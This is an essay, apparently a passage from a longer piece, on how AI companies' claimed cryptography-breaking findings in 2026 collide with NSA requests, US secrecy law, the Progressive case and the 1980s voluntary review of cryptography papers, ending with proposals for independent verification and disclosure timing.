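A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. Critics have made this charge since at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

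AI companies now have more money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to go public soon, in potentially record-breaking offerings. OpenAI had just warned that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, which investors could easily read as good news. It said that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities at first.

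The companies can reply that warnings also hurt them. Withholding a model means giving up sales, and a public claim to have weakened the internet's security invites the regulation that most companies try to avoid. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months.

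The reply is fairly convincing for the December findings, because two governments have vouched that they have some real basis. It is weaker for claims that nobody with access has checked. A warning can be true even if the company profits from it, so examining the company's motives can't settle whether the warning is true. It can only show how much checking the claim needs, and a claim from a company about to sell shares needs a lot of checking.

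### When a company's discovery becomes a state secret

American officials may classify information about cryptology, but the classification order does not cover information a company produced for itself unless the government gains control of it. Anthropic and OpenAI made the December 2026 findings themselves, apparently with their own models and money.

If an NSA mathematician writes an analysis of a company's finding, it is government information and the agency can classify it immediately. The company's own notes generally do not become classified just because the NSA has a copy. But this distinction can quickly become unclear. If the government pays for the next stage of the research, the results may belong to it. If NSA staff tell the company's researchers how the finding compares with what the agency already knew, the researchers then know a state secret that is mixed up with their own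 work, and they may no longer be free to discuss either.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of a defense agency decides that publishing the patent application would harm national security. This applies even to inventors who have no other obligation to the government and received no public money. Each order normally lasts a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who violates an order can be imprisoned for up to two years. Inventors under an order may claim compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

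The Act was already awkward to apply to cryptography in the 1980s. In January 1987 the patent office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli researchers who had invented a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. They had to warn every American who knew of the work not to disclose it, although they had already presented it at conferences in several countries. The government withdrew the order within days of the news becoming public.

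The Act hardly matters to an AI developer unless the developer applies for a patent, and an attack on a cipher may be too close to pure mathematics to patent.

Nuclear weapons data is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about the design of nuclear weapons, whatever its source, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government tested this rule in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), after the freelance writer Howard Morland used public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing the technical parts of Morland's article.

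The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read the government's secret filings, but could not discuss them with their clients. Morland and the editors had refused clearances because they would have had to sign secrecy agreements. About six months after the injunction, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by a computer programmer that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

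Congress has passed no such rule for cryptography. If it did, the rule would cover a professor working by hand as well as a company with a data center, and it could not bind anyone abroad. Soghoian told Reuters that restrictions on American companies would fail for that reason: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Warren could assume that few people would ever try to build a hydrogen bomb, but anyone with a strong enough AI model can look for weaknesses in a cipher.

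Export-control law can restrict some private technical information without classifying it, but the government tried to control strong encryption that way in the 1990s and largely gave up. To get a court order against publication, the government would also have to meet a very heavy burden under the First Amendment. These obstacles probably explain why the NSA has so far asked the companies to pause.

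### The review of cryptography papers in the 1980s

The NSA has relied on requests before. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned the main professional society for electrical engineers that publishing papers on cryptography might violate arms-export rules. University researchers were alarmed. After further disputes, the American Council on Education brought together academics and an NSA lawyer, and in 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system:

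1. An author sends a manuscript on cryptography to the NSA before publishing it.
2. The agency reads it promptly and, if it sees a danger, asks for changes, deletions or a delay. It explains why as far as secrecy allows.
3. If the author disagrees, a five-member committee gives its advice. The NSA's director appoints two members and the president's science adviser chooses the other three from a list of nominees supplied by the council.
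4. The author decides whether to comply.

One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device he had tried to patent, then lifted it after protests. Davida thought that review would discourage research and that the agency should protect its work by staying ahead of other researchers.

Other researchers worried about the NSA's conflict of interest. The agency protects American communications but also reads foreign ones, which strong public ciphers make harder. An author without a clearance might also have to weigh an objection without hearing the reason for it. She could lose credit for a discovery because of a delay, and a voluntary system might become compulsory once everyone was used to it.

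Many authors sent their papers to the NSA, and the agency seldom objected. In 1989, however, Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. But someone who had received the paper for review passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Merkle's work appeared at a major conference the following year.

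A company with government contracts has more to lose than a professor does by refusing a government request to suppress research, and the researcher who did the work may have no say in the company's decision. This also applies to AI developers, which sell to the government and want its goodwill on export rules, antitrust and other matters.

The arrangement Geo News describes would go further than the one in 1981. The NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a "first look" at any significant findings. It has shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The current pause stops research before there is a paper to review, whereas the old system dealt with finished papers and left the decision to the author. Nobody has announced an appeals committee.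 Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified them.

### A cleared checker and a second layer of secrecy

The government's involvement has clear advantages. The companies could hand a dangerous finding to people who could understand it and already had rules for protecting it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The agency can also warn the operators of military networks in more detail than any company could safely publish. Sam Altman defended the government's role on a podcast, saying it was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results because codebreaking is a "huge national security issue".

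But Whitehouse confirmed only a piece of mathematics, not that the companies had reported it promptly, guarded it well or been right to keep testing. The NSA could probably find out whether they had, but it may have little reason to tell anyone, particularly if it wants the companies to keep reporting what they find.

Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, it might have been using them to read foreign messages, and it would have had its own reasons for controlling what the companies could publish. Only people with access to classified information can say whether this is true. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery is new counts against the theory, though he might not know everything the Americans know.

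The joint statement shows how trade secrecy and state secrecy can combine. The companies argued that testing models on cryptography gives defenders time, and cited a prominent cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. They did not mention that, according to Reuters, they had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Someone who read only the statement would have misunderstood what the companies were doing.

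VandeHei, citing unnamed sources, reports that the labs and the government had been discussing the findings since the summer and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's approach. If he is right, the public can no longer tell whether a developer delayed a model out of caution or because an official objected, so cautious companies get no credit for the delay and reckless ones can avoid embarrassment.

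The rules for this supervision are hard to find. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments. Because the companies have agreed to cooperate, no judge has had to rule on what the government may demand. *The Progressive* lost at first, but the government had to defend its position in open court and Warren had to write an opinion that people could criticize.

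Secrecy at the government's request could also protect a company from later lawsuits. If a bank sued a developer for mishandling a finding about the bank's encryption, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, as it did in the AT&T case.

Congress can look behind both layers of secrecy, since the intelligence committees can question the NSA in closed session about what the companies told it and when. They could also ask whether the agency has used the companies' findings for its own purposes. An executive-branch procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is supposed to weigh the value of exploiting a flaw against that of getting it fixed. However, the NSA serves as the process's secretariat, and the published charter for the process recognizes that agreements with private companies may restrict what the government discloses.

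The companies could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full technical report now, so that they could not quietly improve their account later. They could ask the government to let a few independent cryptographers read the report and publish one agreed sentence about whether the public description is fair. That would help answer Soghoian's complaint that experts who know the facts are not allowed to discuss them.

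It is harder to decide when to publish the attacks themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems by mid-2027, but Britain gives organizations until the end of 2030 to move even their highest-priority systems, and publishing before then could expose those that haven't finished. The dates on which each company found and reported its weaknesses could be published much sooner. Once other laboratories have models of similar strength, those dates will be of little use to an attacker, and they would let the public check whether "promptly" meant days or months.
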